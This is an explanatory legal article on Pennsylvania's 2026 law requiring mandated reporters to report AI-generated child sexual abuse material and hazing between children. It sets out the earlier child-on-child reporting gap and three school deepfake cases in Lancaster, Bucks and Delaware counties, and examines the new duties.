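# Pennsylvania's 2026 law on reporting AI-generated child sexual abuse material and hazing

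## Child abuse reporting in Pennsylvania before the new law

Pennsylvania's House Bill 2474 requires teachers, doctors, coaches and other adults who work with children to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the state. CSAM is sexual imagery of a minor, which the criminal law formerly called child pornography. The duty also covers images made with artificial intelligence (AI) and images made by a minor. The state forwards the reports to police, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). The law also makes hazing between children reportable. Both chambers of the General Assembly, the state legislature, passed the bill unanimously on October 21, 2026, and Governor Josh Shapiro signed it the next day, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania passes anti-hazing law in wake of Cheltenham High School scandal*. The older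 rules apply until the law takes effect on January 20, 2027.

Those rules are in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Child Protective Services Law* (1990), Chapter 63 of Title 23 of the state's statutes. Its purposes are to encourage more complete reporting of suspected abuse, to involve police in the response, and to set up a service in every county that investigates reports and helps the families concerned.

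### Who must report, and to whom

A mandated reporter is an adult who is legally required to report suspected child abuse, usually because of a job or volunteer role with children. Section 6311 of the chapter lists sixteen groups, including licensed health professionals, school employees, child-care workers, clergy, police officers, foster parents, and library staff who have direct contact with children. School office and support staff count as school employees only if they have direct contact with children. Volunteers, such as unpaid football coaches, are mandated reporters if they are an integral part of a regularly scheduled program and have children in their care or direct contact with them.

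The duty to report begins when a reporter has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child is a victim of abuse, which requires less than proof or certainty. The reporter need not have met the child or know who committed the abuse. The duty applies, for instance, when someone specifically tells the reporter that an identifiable child is a victim, or when the reporter works for a school responsible for the child and has grounds for suspicion. School staff must make the report first and then immediately notify the person in charge. One report from the school satisfies the chapter, even if several teachers know of the suspected abuse.

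People who are not mandated reporters may report suspected abuse but have no duty to do so. This distinction matters for AI-generated images because mandated reporters also have no duty to report something that falls outside the legal definition of child abuse.

Reports go to ChildLine, a hotline that the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services runs around the clock. Mandated reporters can also file electronically. ChildLine's caseworkers collect what the caller knows and refer the matter to the appropriate agency. The department counted 39,486 reports of suspected child abuse in 2025, down from 41,070 in 2024. In both years 11.6 percent of reports, or about 4,600 in 2025, were "substantiated", which means that an investigation found substantial evidence of abuse by a perpetrator, or that a court case or similar proceeding confirmed it. A low share is roughly what one would expect, because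 the system asks people to report on suspicion.

### Who investigates

Pennsylvania's 67 counties run its child welfare system through their children and youth offices, which the state licenses and oversees. Nearly 3,000 county caseworkers and supervisors investigate possible abuse, manage cases, monitor foster care and arrange services for families. Police and prosecutors handle crimes.

Who handles a report depends on whether the act may be a crime and whether the suspected person is a "perpetrator", a term with a special meaning in this chapter. Section 6334.1 divides the work as follows.

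| Person suspected of the abuse | Possible crime? | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|
| A perpetrator | No | County agency |
| A perpetrator | Yes | County agency and police, jointly |
| Someone who is not a perpetrator | Yes | Police alone |

A county agency also assesses any child who seems to need other protective services. A police officer who receives a report of suspected abuse must ordinarily notify the department at once, but need not do so when the suspect is a child who is not legally a perpetrator. Some cases between children can therefore stay with the local police and never reach ChildLine.

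### Perpetrators and other children

In ordinary speech a perpetrator is anyone who does the harm. The Pennsylvania General Assembly gave the word a closed list of meanings. For harmful acts (a shorter list applies to failures to act), only these people can be perpetrators:

- a parent of the child, or a parent's current or former spouse or partner;
- a person aged 14 or older who is responsible for the child's welfare, or who has direct contact with children as an employee of a school or child-care service or through a program or activity;
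- a person aged 14 or older who lives in the child's home;
- a relative aged 18 or older who lives elsewhere, up to the third degree of kinship;
- a person aged 18 or older who engages the child in sex trafficking or other severe forms of trafficking.

The people on the list are mostly family, household members and caregivers, which fits a chapter whose remedies are largely services for families. An adult stranger is generally not on the list, but a stranger's act can still count as child abuse because the definition in section 6303 depends on what the person did and their state of mind. Under the table's last row, such cases go to the police.

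Under section 6304(f), which took effect at the end of 2014, harm that one child causes another is not child abuse unless the child who caused it is a perpetrator. This child-on-child exclusion applies to anyone under 18. It covers most of what students do to one another, because a student who does not live with classmates or have charge of them is not usually a perpetrator.

The exclusion has an exception for six crimes, which mandated reporters must report even when a child commits them. In rough terms they are:

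- rape, meaning sexual intercourse by force or threat, or with someone unable to consent;
- involuntary deviate sexual intercourse, the corresponding crime for oral and anal sex;
- sexual assault, which is intercourse of either kind without consent;
- aggravated indecent assault, which involves penetration with a part of the body;
- indecent assault, or sexual touching;
- indecent exposure.

The exception only makes the listed acts "subject to the reporting requirements of this chapter". They remain outside the definition of child abuse when the child responsible is not a perpetrator. A staff analysis of House Bill 2474, included in the Pennsylvania House Judiciary Committee's *House Judiciary Committee Voting Meeting* (2026), blurs this point by describing the list as offenses not excluded from the definition. Only a report that involves a perpetrator can be substantiated, so a county agency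 cannot record a finding of child abuse against a student who gropes a classmate, though the student may face a police investigation and juvenile court.

All six crimes are physical acts committed against or in front of another person. None covers making, keeping or sharing images. The chapter's general definition of "sexual abuse or exploitation" includes thirteen named offenses, one of which is the crime in section 6312 of Title 18, the state's criminal code, which prohibits CSAM. Legislators had therefore counted CSAM as child abuse in general but left it off the shorter list that applies when a child is responsible.

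Hazing was also missing from the shorter list. State Senator Lisa Baker said in the Times Leader's *LEGISLATIVE ROUNDUP* that she co-authored the new law's hazing provisions because state law did not recognize hazing as child abuse when another child committed it.

### A deepfake of a classmate

The exclusion dates from a time when making a sexual picture of a student generally required the student to undress in front of a camera. *Deep Fake Images and Sextortion*, from the state education department's Office of School Climate and Well-Being, warns that AI tools let people "easily and quickly" create images of real people in situations that never happened. A student can now turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed classmate, such as one posted on social media, into a realistic fake nude without the classmate being present or knowing about it.

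Suppose that in 2025 a 15-year-old boy makes such a deepfake of a girl in his class and sends it to his friends, one of whom tells a teacher. The teacher is a mandated reporter, the girl is a student at the school, and the friend's account gives reasonable cause to believe that the boy made the picture. But the boy is not related to the girl, does not live with her and has no responsibility for her care, so he is not a perpetrator. The exclusion therefore applies, and his act is not child abuse. None of the six listed crimes that would make the act reportable despite the exclusion applies, because he has not touched the girl or exposed himself to her. Under the text of the chapter, the teacher has no duty to call ChildLine.

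By then the boy's conduct could already be a crime. Before late 2024 this was in doubt, because the older criminal laws did not clearly cover fabricated images. State Senator Tracy Pennycuick told PublicSource that legislators "were hearing from the DA that it wasn't illegal". In response, she sponsored Senate Bill 1213, which Shapiro signed in October 2024 as Act 125. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, a law firm's guide to state legislation, lists its effective date as December 28, 2024. Act 125 brought AI-generated CSAM under section 6312, making it an offense to intentionally view or possess it. The act also extended section 3131, on the distribution of intimate images, to AI-generated sexual depictions spread to harass, annoy or alarm another person.

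Making something a crime does not by itself require anyone to report it. A criminal statute applies to the person who makes, holds or spreads the image, while a reporting statute applies to the adult who finds out. Pennsylvania keeps the two in separate titles of its code, and they are connected only where one cites the other. For harm between children, that connection is the list of six crimes, which cites neither section 6312 nor section 3131. Act 125 could therefore widen both offenses without adding to what a teacher had to report about a student.

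It probably did widen the duty to report in other cases. The general definition of sexual abuse or exploitation includes section 6312 by number, so an AI-generated image that falls under that section seems to count as child abuse whenever the exclusion does not apply. If the boy in the example is the girl's stepbrother and lives in her home, or is a counselor at her summer camp, he is a perpetrator at 15 and the teacher must report him. If he has just turned 18, the exclusion does not protect him because he is no longer a child, and the teacher must again report him, though the case is for the police alone. These results are odd because the picture is the same in every case, and presumably so is the harm to the girl.

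It is also unclear whether a teacher must report when nobody knows who made the image. A mandated reporter does not have to identify the person responsible before reporting, and an adult might have made an anonymous picture. A teacher who finds a fake nude circulating among students arguably has reasonable cause to suspect child abuse until it becomes clear that a classmate made it, though one could also argue that the obvious suspect in a school is another student. The chapter does not resolve this question, and a teacher would have had to decide quickly, because mandated reporters must report immediately when the duty applies.

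Teachers could still call ChildLine voluntarily. The chapter gives immunity from civil and criminal liability to people who report suspected child abuse in good faith, whether or not they had to report, and ChildLine can pass on information that calls for another kind of investigation. But the law did not require a call, so the decision was left to individual schools, which may have reasons to keep a scandal quiet. In December 2024 the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office examined one school's failure to report AI-generated nudes of its students and concluded that "the letter of the law" had not obliged anyone at the school to call ChildLine about them.

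Pennycuick also came to see Act 125 as a partial remedy. In the Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Protecting Children from Being Exploited by AI Technology* (2026), the senator wrote that prosecutors had filed dozens of cases under the act by September 2026, but that school personnel still had no duty to report certain incidents in which one child made such material of another. Pennycuick and two colleagues had introduced Senate Bill 1050 in October 2025 to require these reports, and the Senate passed it that November. House Bill 2474, introduced in April 2026, used much the same language.

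## How reports were missed or delayed in three school cases

Two school scandals prompted House Bill 2474, according to its sponsor, state Representative Nikki Rivera of Lancaster County. In the first, two students at a private school in that county made sexual deepfakes of dozens of girls in 2023 and 2024. In the second, students at a public middle school in Bucks County did the same to about a dozen classmates in 2025. A May 2026 press release from Pennsylvania House Democrats, *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA House*, states that in both cases the images "went unreported to law enforcement". That is nearly right for the Lancaster County case, but the Bucks County school did call the police, and the dispute there is over how long it waited.

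A third case began in December 2025 at Radnor High School, outside Philadelphia, a few weeks after the state Senate passed its own reporting bill. The district says it contacted the police on the day it spoke with the families, yet parents objected to almost everything that followed. The case therefore helps show the limits of what a duty to report can fix.

### Lancaster Country Day School

The fullest account of the early events comes from the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, which investigated both the students and the school. With some dates added from other sources, the sequence is:

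- November 2023: One of the two boys posted an altered image, apparently by mistake, in an online chat room that other students at the school used. A student deleted the picture and removed the boy from the chat. The same month, the school received an anonymous tip about a rumor that a named student had AI-altered nudes of other students and had sent them through Discord, a messaging platform, or other apps. The school told neither the police nor ChildLine.
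- May 2024: The school received more information about the same allegations, and parents began to hear about the images. On May 29 a parent went to the police, according to a lawsuit that Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarizes.
- June 4, 2024: The school filed a report with ChildLine but did not separately notify the police.
- August 2024: Investigators seized a student's phone, as Scolforo (2024), in *A teen boy has been removed from school*, reported for the Associated Press.
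- December 5, 2024: The district attorney announced charges against two boys and said that no school official would face any.

The police thus learned of the images about six months after the school did, and they learned from a parent.

The school's response to the 2023 tip is in dispute. Matt Micciche, then the head of school, told police that the student had denied the allegations, according to an affidavit that Scolforo quotes. The families now suing allege that the school did little more than interview the student. They say staff did not question other students, look at any devices or tell the parents of girls who might be in the pictures.

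*School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (WHP 580, 2026) describes the school's motion to dismiss, which argues that law enforcement already had the tip because it came through Safe2Say Something, an anonymous school safety tip line run by the state Attorney General's Office. The school also says that it reported the findings of its own investigation to the office in December 2023, and that the office could have investigated the matter or referred it to local police but chose to do neither. A spokesperson for the office told the Associated Press in 2024 that staff generally send tips to the relevant police or school personnel for review, and had done so in this case. If both accounts are accurate, the state sent the tip to the school and the school sent its findings to the state, but neither contacted the local police.

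Meanwhile, the boys kept trading altered pictures in a private Discord chat and opened several email accounts to keep using an AI application that made them wait between batches, according to the District Attorney's Office. The families allege that this continued until at least May 2024. Police eventually recovered 347 images and videos. The district attorney gave no dates for the files, so it is unclear how many an earlier report would have prevented. One mother learned of the images when she picked up her daughter from school and found her crying. She told the principal that she would call the police if the school did not, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024).

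Published counts of the victims differ, mostly because investigators were still finding them. Police first identified 22 victims and then 46, made up of 38 current and eight former students, according to a November 2024 report from the Lancaster newspaper LNP, republished by Government Technology. By December the total was 60. The district attorney described this group both as 48 students at the school and 12 acquaintances of students, and as 59 minors and one person over 18. The prosecution's 59 counts correspond to the minors. Some later reports give the number as "at least 59" because the boys also altered pictures of people whom investigators had not identified by March 2026 (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*).

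### Why prosecutors charged the students and not the school

District Attorney Heather Adams found "no criminal failure" by any school employee, because the child-on-child exclusion applied and none of the charges was among its six exceptions.

Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer for the parents, had argued the opposite a few weeks earlier in a letter to the school's trustees, which Government Technology reproduces in full. He wrote that mandated reporters must report an allegation whether or not they believe it, and that sexual deepfakes of children were already illegal under state and federal law. The first point is sound, but the second does not show that the school had to report a crime between children. Adams's reading fits the text of the statute better, though Adams evidently disliked the result and urged legislators to add AI-generated material to the mandatory reporting laws.

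Parents and students put pressure on the school's leaders despite the finding. Most of the 225 upper school students walked out on November 8, 2024. In a letter three days later, Faranda-Diedrich gave the head of school and the board president 48 hours to resign. Both had left their positions by the end of that week, a day after parents sued.

The students' cases took much longer. On March 12, 2026, both boys, by then 16, admitted in juvenile court to 59 felony counts of manufacturing CSAM, a conspiracy charge and a misdemeanor, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). They were 14 when they made the images. On March 25, Judge Leonard Brown ordered six months of probation and 60 hours of community service for each. He also barred contact with the victims and required $12,000 in restitution toward counseling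 costs, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation* (2026). If the boys stay out of trouble, the court can expunge the case after two years.

Juvenile hearings in Pennsylvania are normally closed, but this one was open, and more than 100 students and parents attended. Victims described having to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. They also described anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating on schoolwork and fear that the images would resurface. Brown told the boys that adults who had done the same would probably be going to state prison, and said that neither had apologized. Lawyers for one boy later said he was "extremely remorseful". According to CBS News' *Pennsylvania teenagers get probation after using AI to create fake nudes*, they said he had helped gather the original photographs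 but had not operated the AI generator or distributed any images.

The other boy's lawyer, Heidi Freese, said the charges raised "very interesting, underlying legal issues" that would have to wait for a different case. She did not elaborate, but one is probably whether the older criminal law covered altered images, since the boys made theirs before Act 125 took effect. Their admissions meant the court did not have to decide that question.

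### The lawsuits

Parents representing 46 victims sued the school, its head and its board president in November 2024, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster School Faces Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Explicit Photos of Student* (2024). A separate federal lawsuit followed on June 15, 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *Pa. school sued over deepfake nude images of students*. In its latest version, filed on November 23, 2026, 13 students and 18 of their parents are suing the school, the two boys, the boys' parents and up to ten AI companies they have not yet been able to identify.

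The plaintiffs accuse the school of negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress and violating Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money. For the Title IX claim, they must show "deliberate indifference" to harassment of students by other students. They also allege that the school obstructed the police investigation and that an administrator told parents "boys will be boys". All of these allegations remain unproven. The plaintiffs want damages and a court order requiring the school to adopt mandatory reporting policies and training.

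The plaintiffs allege that the school never reported the suspected abuse to ChildLine, but the district attorney found that it did so on June 4, 2024. Both accounts can be true if the allegation concerns only the 2023 tip. If it covers the whole period, the district attorney's finding is the better evidence, because that office investigated the question and gave a specific date.

The lawsuit shows that a school can face a civil claim for staying silent even when doing so was not a crime. But a civil claim comes years later, and a teacher needs a rule when deciding what to do about a tip.

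### What a duty to report would have changed in Lancaster

A clear duty to report would most likely have changed the outcome in November 2023. The school had a tip that named a student and described the alleged conduct. A student's denial does not remove reasonable suspicion, and a school that must report on suspicion has no reason to settle the facts first. A report to ChildLine that month could have brought in the police half a year earlier, while the boys were still making images.

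A cautious administrator might have argued that the tip fell short of reasonable cause, because it passed on a rumor and, as the district attorney describes it, named the suspect but none of the girls. That argument would have been much weaker by May 2024, when a second set of allegations matched the first. A duty to report CSAM would also have helped less in 2023 than it would after Act 125 settled that the term covers fabricated images.

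A report does not guarantee an investigation. The Attorney General's Office handled the Safe2Say tip in 2023, and no police inquiry followed. A mandatory report to ChildLine would have helped only if ChildLine had forwarded it to the police and they had acted on it.

Some of the families' complaints concern matters that no reporting law covers. The plaintiffs allege that the school questioned only the suspect and did not keep the girls' parents informed, but a school could do both even after promptly calling ChildLine.

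### Council Rock

The second case took place at Newtown Middle School, in the Council Rock School District in Bucks County. The dates come mainly from parents interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates*. By their account, boys at the school told the principal about the images on Friday, March 14, 2025. The principal met with the accused boy and his father instead of calling the police. On Monday, March 17, a girl came home and told her mother that a classmate had made naked images of her. The mother called the principal, who said there was a list of parents to contact and she had "just not gotten to it". Police later told parents that the school had contacted the police five days after the boys' report, which would be March 19.

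The district has answered the charge of delay without giving the date it notified police. *Council Rock School Board Addresses AI-Image Case* (Duffey, 2025) reports that the school board's president, Edward Tate, read a statement in August 2025 saying that staff had told law enforcement within minutes of receiving credible information. A district spokesperson, Andrea Mangold, later told the Inquirer that the police investigation "began promptly upon the district's notification" but declined to discuss the timing of that notification.

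These statements and the parents' account could both be true. An investigation can begin promptly after a late call. Administrators could also have spent five days looking into the boys' report, then called the police within minutes of deciding it was credible. The two sides may disagree about what should trigger the duty to report. If reasonable suspicion triggers it, the duty would have begun on March 14, when students told the principal about the images.

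In both accounts the school contacted the police, so the press release is wrong that the Bucks County images went unreported. "Unreported" may have meant "not reported in time". The release also gives the number of victims as 12, while the parents counted 11.

Police obtained images by subpoenaing Snapchat, and the company's data led them to a second boy, according to the parents. The parents believe that there were more pictures and videos than the police saw, and that the five-day delay gave the boys time to delete them. They cannot show this, and nobody may ever be able to, because deleted files leave little evidence. Police charged two juveniles with unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor. The county district attorney's office would not discuss the case further because it involved juveniles.

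Of the three cases, a clear duty to report would have made the most direct difference at Council Rock. Students there described the images to the principal in person, while Lancaster's administrators had a rumor from an anonymous source. Had an immediate report been required, the call to the authorities would have come before the meeting with the accused boy's father, and the police would have had a better chance of securing the phones.

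Such a rule would not have addressed the parents' other main complaint. They say that the district never told the wider community what had happened, even after the police had charged two boys, and that other families kept treating the matter as a rumor. The district replied that student privacy laws limited what it could share. It also said that the images were not believed to have originated on school grounds or during school hours, which made the case primarily one for law enforcement. That may fairly describe the limits on school discipline, but it does not explain a delay in calling the police, since a school that thinks a matter belongs to the police has, if anything, more reason to call them at once.

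### Radnor

On the evening of December 2, 2025, five freshman girls at Radnor High School heard that a male classmate had made sexual videos of them. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes messages in which the boy told friends he had spent $250 on an app. The next morning, the girls' parents emailed the school asking it to investigate and help stop any sharing of the videos. Safe2Say also received two calls, according to school officials cited in O'Halloran's *Mom, they think I'm lying* (2026).

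In this case, the district says it did what the Lancaster and Council Rock parents had wanted. A spokesperson, Theji Brennan, told the Inquirer that administrators contacted the police and child welfare authorities on the day they spoke with families. Some parents still doubted that anyone had acted quickly enough. At a school board committee meeting in February 2026, they asked for a rule requiring staff to report such incidents to the police immediately, and one speaker said the boy had had plenty of time to destroy evidence.

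Nobody outside the boy's circle seems to have seen the videos. Police told parents that the boy admitted making videos of the girls dancing in bikinis, but that he had deleted the app and the videos were not on his phone. The parents doubted this because students had told at least one of the girls that she appeared nude. The district says neither its investigation nor the police's found evidence that the images still existed or that anyone had shared them.

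That finding carries less weight because the parents say police did not subpoena the app's maker or any social media company. In Council Rock, such a subpoena produced both the images and a second suspect. The Radnor police chief declined to comment, so the reason for the difference is unknown. Whether to seek a subpoena was up to the police, who decided after the district had reported the case.

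The sharpest dispute is over what the district told other families. In early December the principal wrote to them about "concerns and rumors regarding an AI-generated video" that reportedly showed students "in an inappropriate manner", according to *Radnor High School alerts families to 'inappropriate' AI video depicting students* (Worthington, 2025). A second message, on January 16, 2026, said that the police investigation had ended, that a student had used an app to make other students' photographs "appear to move and dance", and that no evidence shared with law enforcement had "depicted anything inappropriate". On January 23 the police announced that they had charged a juvenile with harassment after investigating possible "non-consensual sexualized imagery of numerous juveniles".

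Brennan explained that the police had helped write the January 16 message and that the chief had signed it too. The wording may have been literally accurate, since the police had no images to look at. But a family reading it would reasonably have concluded that nothing sexual had been alleged and that the matter had ended without charges. Parents told the board that the messages minimized what was already known, according to CBS News' *A juvenile was charged in an AI-generated image case in Radnor Township*.

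Parents also objected to how the school had treated the girls. A male assistant principal interviewed students one at a time, although parents had asked the school to contact them first. One girl called her mother in tears afterward and said, "Mom, they think I'm lying." Parents said the district should have opened a Title IX harassment investigation itself. Instead, it told them to file their own complaints and kept describing the incident as off campus.

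A duty to report would have changed little of this. If the district's account is right, it reported on the first day, though it was not clearly required to. A duty would have made that report certain and might have left a dated record that settled the dispute over speed. It would not have helped the police decide which companies to subpoena, or helped the school decide how to interview a frightened 14-year-old and what to write to the other students' parents.

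Radnor parents took these complaints to Governor Shapiro in March 2026 at a West Chester roundtable on AI in schools, covered in WHYY's *‘Real world consequences’*. One parent said that the police and especially the school had not known how to respond, and that "we were revictimized by the response by the school". A mother whose daughter was among the victims said she had not known whom to call, or whether to save or delete what was on the girl's phone, and that "we should have just gone directly to the police."

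Parents were free to do that all along, as Representative Tim Briggs, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, pointed out when House Bill 2474 passed the House in May. But the bill has no instructions for parents about handling a phone that contains evidence. The Radnor parents had asked Shapiro for a broader measure, statewide standards for how schools respond to deepfakes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pennsylvania Coalition to Advance Respect (PCAR) took a similar view in a statement on the Lancaster lawsuit, calling for a stronger reporting law, trained school staff, clear protocols and money for the rape crisis centers that counsel victims.

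## What House Bill 2474 changes, whom it binds and what silence costs

House Bill 2474 does much less than the Radnor parents asked of Governor Shapiro. As introduced on April 29, 2026, *House Bill No. 2474* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2026) is three pages long and amends two sections of the Child Protective Services Law. It adds crimes to the list in section 6304(f), creates a stand-alone duty to report CSAM in section 6311(e), and applies section 6311(c)'s rules for staff of schools and other institutions to that duty. It has no rules on how schools should question students or what they should tell parents.

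The Senate amended the April version of the bill (Printer's No. 3323) in October, so the wording of the signed law, Act 87 of 2026, may differ. Act 87 definitely adds hazing and takes effect after about three months instead of a year. The Altoona Mirror's summary of the signed law matches the April version on the other main points, including the new image crimes and the reports to ChildLine.

### From Senate Bill 1050 to Act 87

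Senate Bill 1050, the source of most of the wording, contained only the stand-alone duty when Pennycuick and 19 other senators introduced it. The Senate Judiciary Committee added the two image crimes and the change for institutional staff on October 28, according to the marked-up text of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1050* (2025).

The House version came from Rivera and Representative Kristin Marcell, a Republican from Bucks County. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 26–0 on May 4, 2026. Two days later, the Appropriations Committee approved it 37–0 and the full House passed it 201–0, according to FOAC's *Proposed Pennsylvania Gun Legislation HB2474* (2026). That page is part of a gun-rights group's bill tracker, and its heading does not fit this bill. The bill history on the page lists no House amendments.

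The bill then spent five months in the Senate. During that time, a Montgomery County grand jury reported on the hazing of a football player at Cheltenham High School, and Senator Art Haywood (2026) promised to act on its recommendation about how the law should classify hazing. The Times Leader reports that senators added the hazing provisions of Senate Bill 1456 to House Bill 2474 and approved it unanimously. The House agreed to the Senate's changes on October 21. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Second Consideration* (2026), a digest of legislative business, lists the bill as Act 87, dated October 22.

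The digest lists two other acts of the same date that affect what happens after a report. Act 71 provides for a program to investigate and prosecute internet crimes against children. Act 84 creates a fee for people who commit crimes against children. In the version before the House Judiciary Committee in May, the fee was $1,000 for a felony and $400 for a misdemeanor, and the money went to children's advocacy centers, which interview child victims and provide medical evaluations and counseling.

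Under the April version of House Bill 2474, the new duties would not have begun until October 2027. They will instead begin in the middle of a school year, on January 20, 2027. That is 90 days after the governor signed the bill, the same period that Senate Bill 1050 originally had. School officials plan to add hazing to the annual training that teachers, coaches and volunteers complete before they work with students, according to CBS News. Staff who took that training last summer will need an extra session to avoid having the new duty for months before they are trained on it.

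### Additions to the listed crimes

The child-on-child exclusion has had six exceptions since 2014, all of them for physical acts. The April version adds two crimes that involve images:

- unlawful dissemination of an intimate image, under section 3131 of the criminal code;
- sexual abuse of children, under section 6312, which despite its broad name is the CSAM offense.

Hazing probably brings the total to nine. The title of Act 87 still refers only to exclusions from child abuse and to the people who must report, and a crime that students commit against each other fits more naturally under the exclusions.

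These additions cover a 15-year-old who makes a deepfake of a classmate. His teacher must now call ChildLine if the facts give reasonable cause to suspect either image crime. The boy still does not become a perpetrator, because the change affects only what adults must report.

One practical weakness of a list of crimes is that the reporter has to match what a student did to a particular offense. Section 3131 depends partly on whether the person who spread the picture meant to harass, annoy or alarm someone. A boy who shared it to amuse his friends might say he meant none of those things. Of the main charges in the three school cases, the April version lists only manufacturing CSAM, the charge in Lancaster. It leaves out the harassment charge in Radnor and the Bucks County charge, which seems to correspond to section 6321, a lesser offense for minors who send sexual images.

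Even so, the Bucks County and Radnor schools may still have had to report under the new list. The duty to report requires only reasonable cause to suspect a listed crime, and a prosecutor may choose a lesser charge months later for reasons the school could not have known. But a teacher who has just heard about a fake nude is poorly placed to judge which section of the criminal code applies.

### The stand-alone duty

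Section 6311(e) makes most of that comparison unnecessary. In the April version, mandated reporters must report when they have reasonable cause to suspect "the existence of" CSAM or artificially generated CSAM. The duty depends on the criminal code's definitions of those terms, but the reporter does not have to suspect that anyone committed a particular crime. The duty applies whether or not a minor created the material or showed it to others.

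| | Listed crime | Stand-alone duty (April version) |
|---|---|---|
| What the reporter suspects | A listed crime against a child | That CSAM exists, including AI-generated CSAM |
| Does the age of the person responsible matter? | Yes; the list is for crimes that children commit | No |
| Does the reporter need a link to the child? | Yes, through work or a program, unless someone makes a specific disclosure | The text requires none |
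| Does it cover hazing? | Yes, under Act 87 | No |

Under the stand-alone duty, a teacher no longer has to wonder whether an adult or a classmate made an anonymous picture. It also does not matter whether the boy in the example is the girl's classmate, stepbrother or camp counselor.

One might then ask why legislators bothered to expand the list, since Senate Bill 1050 had started without that change. A likely reason is that the two provisions cover different gaps. Suppose a student tells a counselor that a boy made sexual videos of classmates and then deleted everything, as Radnor police said the boy there had done. If the counselor believes this, it is hard to say that the counselor suspects the "existence" of material. The boy may still have committed a listed crime by making it, and deleting the file does not undo that. (In practice few people can be sure that no copy survives, so the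 stand-alone duty would often apply as well.)

The list also changes the exclusion. Without the additions, a teacher would have to report a classmate's deepfake as material, while another part of the same chapter still excluded making it from the reporting rules. That would invite the same argument the Lancaster school used to win.

The word "existence" also matters for schools that learn of images before January 20, 2027. A principal who stays silent in December 2026 does not break this duty, because it has not yet begun. But a principal who still has reason on January 20 to think the images are on students' phones has reasonable cause to suspect their existence that day. The safer reading is that the principal must report them then.

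### What changes for schools, hospitals and other institutions

The amendment to section 6311(c) consists of a cross-reference. The existing rules apply when staff must report suspected abuse under subsection (b), and the April version adds "or (e)". Staff who suspect that material exists must therefore report immediately, before they tell the person in charge, and one report from the institution is again enough. Two other rules also extend to these reports:

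- The person in charge, or someone that person designates, must help the institution cooperate with the investigation.
- A criminal statute on intimidation, retaliation and obstruction in child abuse cases applies to anyone who interferes.

A principal is a school employee and so has a personal duty to report. A teacher who hears first does not need the principal's permission to report, and the principal has no power to delay that report while looking into the matter.

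The word "immediately" also comes from the cross-reference. After the House vote, Rivera said in a Pennsylvania House Democrats press release that the bill made it "crystal clear" that mandated reporters must report at once when a child is creating CSAM. The April wording of the stand-alone duty sets no deadline of its own. Staff of institutions get one through section 6311(c), but a foster parent or a therapist in solo practice does not obviously count as staff. Senate Bill 1050, as introduced, was clearer. It would have required a report "in accordance with section 6313", the section on reporting procedure, which requires every mandated reporter to report immediately. Even under the April wording, a court would probably expect the same speed from a foster parent, since a slow report would defeat the bill's purpose.

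### The sixteen groups of mandated reporters

House Bill 2474 does not add anyone to the list of mandated reporters. That list, in section 6311(a), took most of its present form from the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 21* (2013), which became law in 2014. It covers these adults:

1. people with a state license or certificate in a health-related field;
2. medical examiners, coroners and funeral directors;
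3. employees of licensed health care facilities who admit, examine, care for or treat people;
4. school employees;
5. child-care employees who have direct contact with children at work;
6. clergy and other spiritual leaders of established religious organizations;
7. people, paid or unpaid, who are an integral part of a regularly scheduled program and are responsible for children or have direct contact with them;
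8. employees of social services agencies who have direct contact with children at work;
9. police officers and other law enforcement officials;
10. certified emergency medical workers;
11. public library employees who have direct contact with children at work;
12. people who work under someone in most of the other groups and have direct contact with children at work;
13. independent contractors, such as a music teacher whom a school hires for a program;
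14. attorneys affiliated with an organization that is responsible for children, such as a school;
15. foster parents;
16. adult relatives who care for a child in certain homes that the state supervises or licenses.

Being a parent does not by itself put someone on the list of mandated reporters. The Lancaster mother who told the principal that she would call the police herself had no legal duty to do so, and would have none under Act 87. Students have no duty either. The list is limited to adults, so a 17-year-old camp counselor cannot be a mandated reporter, although he or she can be a perpetrator.

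The chapter excuses police officers from notifying the department when the suspect is a child who is not a perpetrator, but the April version has no such exception to the stand-alone duty. Read literally, that duty requires a detective who finds a student's deepfakes on a phone to report them to ChildLine, which must then send a copy of the report to the police. Detectives who investigate CSAM full-time would have to call every day. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this, and the department may have to tell police how to avoid it.

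### Whether the duty applies outside work

Under the ordinary rules in section 6311(b), a mandated reporter usually has a duty to report only if they have some connection with the child through a job, a scheduled program or an organization. The duty also applies anywhere if someone specifically tells the reporter that an identifiable child is a victim of child abuse, or if a person aged 14 or older tells the reporter that they themselves have committed it.

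The April version of the stand-alone duty has no comparable conditions. It applies to "a mandated reporter enumerated in subsection (a)" who has reasonable cause to suspect that the material exists. Suppose a nurse's teenage son mentions at dinner that a fake nude of a girl at another school is going around in a group chat. The nurse does not treat the girl or know who she is, so the ordinary rules probably do not require a report. The literal wording of section 6311(e) requires the nurse to call ChildLine anyway.

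The duty could be read more narrowly. Subsection (a) mostly defines the groups by their work, and some of them by contact with children "in the course of employment", so one could infer that the duty applies only while they are working. A literal reading also has no natural limit, because almost every adult has reasonable cause to suspect that CSAM exists somewhere on the internet. Courts avoid absurd results and would surely require suspicion about particular material.

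Even so, the literal reading is stronger in the nurse's case. Subsection (b) already contained the work-related conditions, and legislators did not repeat them for the stand-alone duty. They also wrote the new cross-reference in subsection (c) for people who report "in the capacity as a member of the staff", which suggests that someone might have to report in another capacity. Reporting the group chat takes the nurse a few minutes, while relying on the narrower reading risks a criminal charge if a court disagrees, assuming the penalties cover the stand-alone duty at all.

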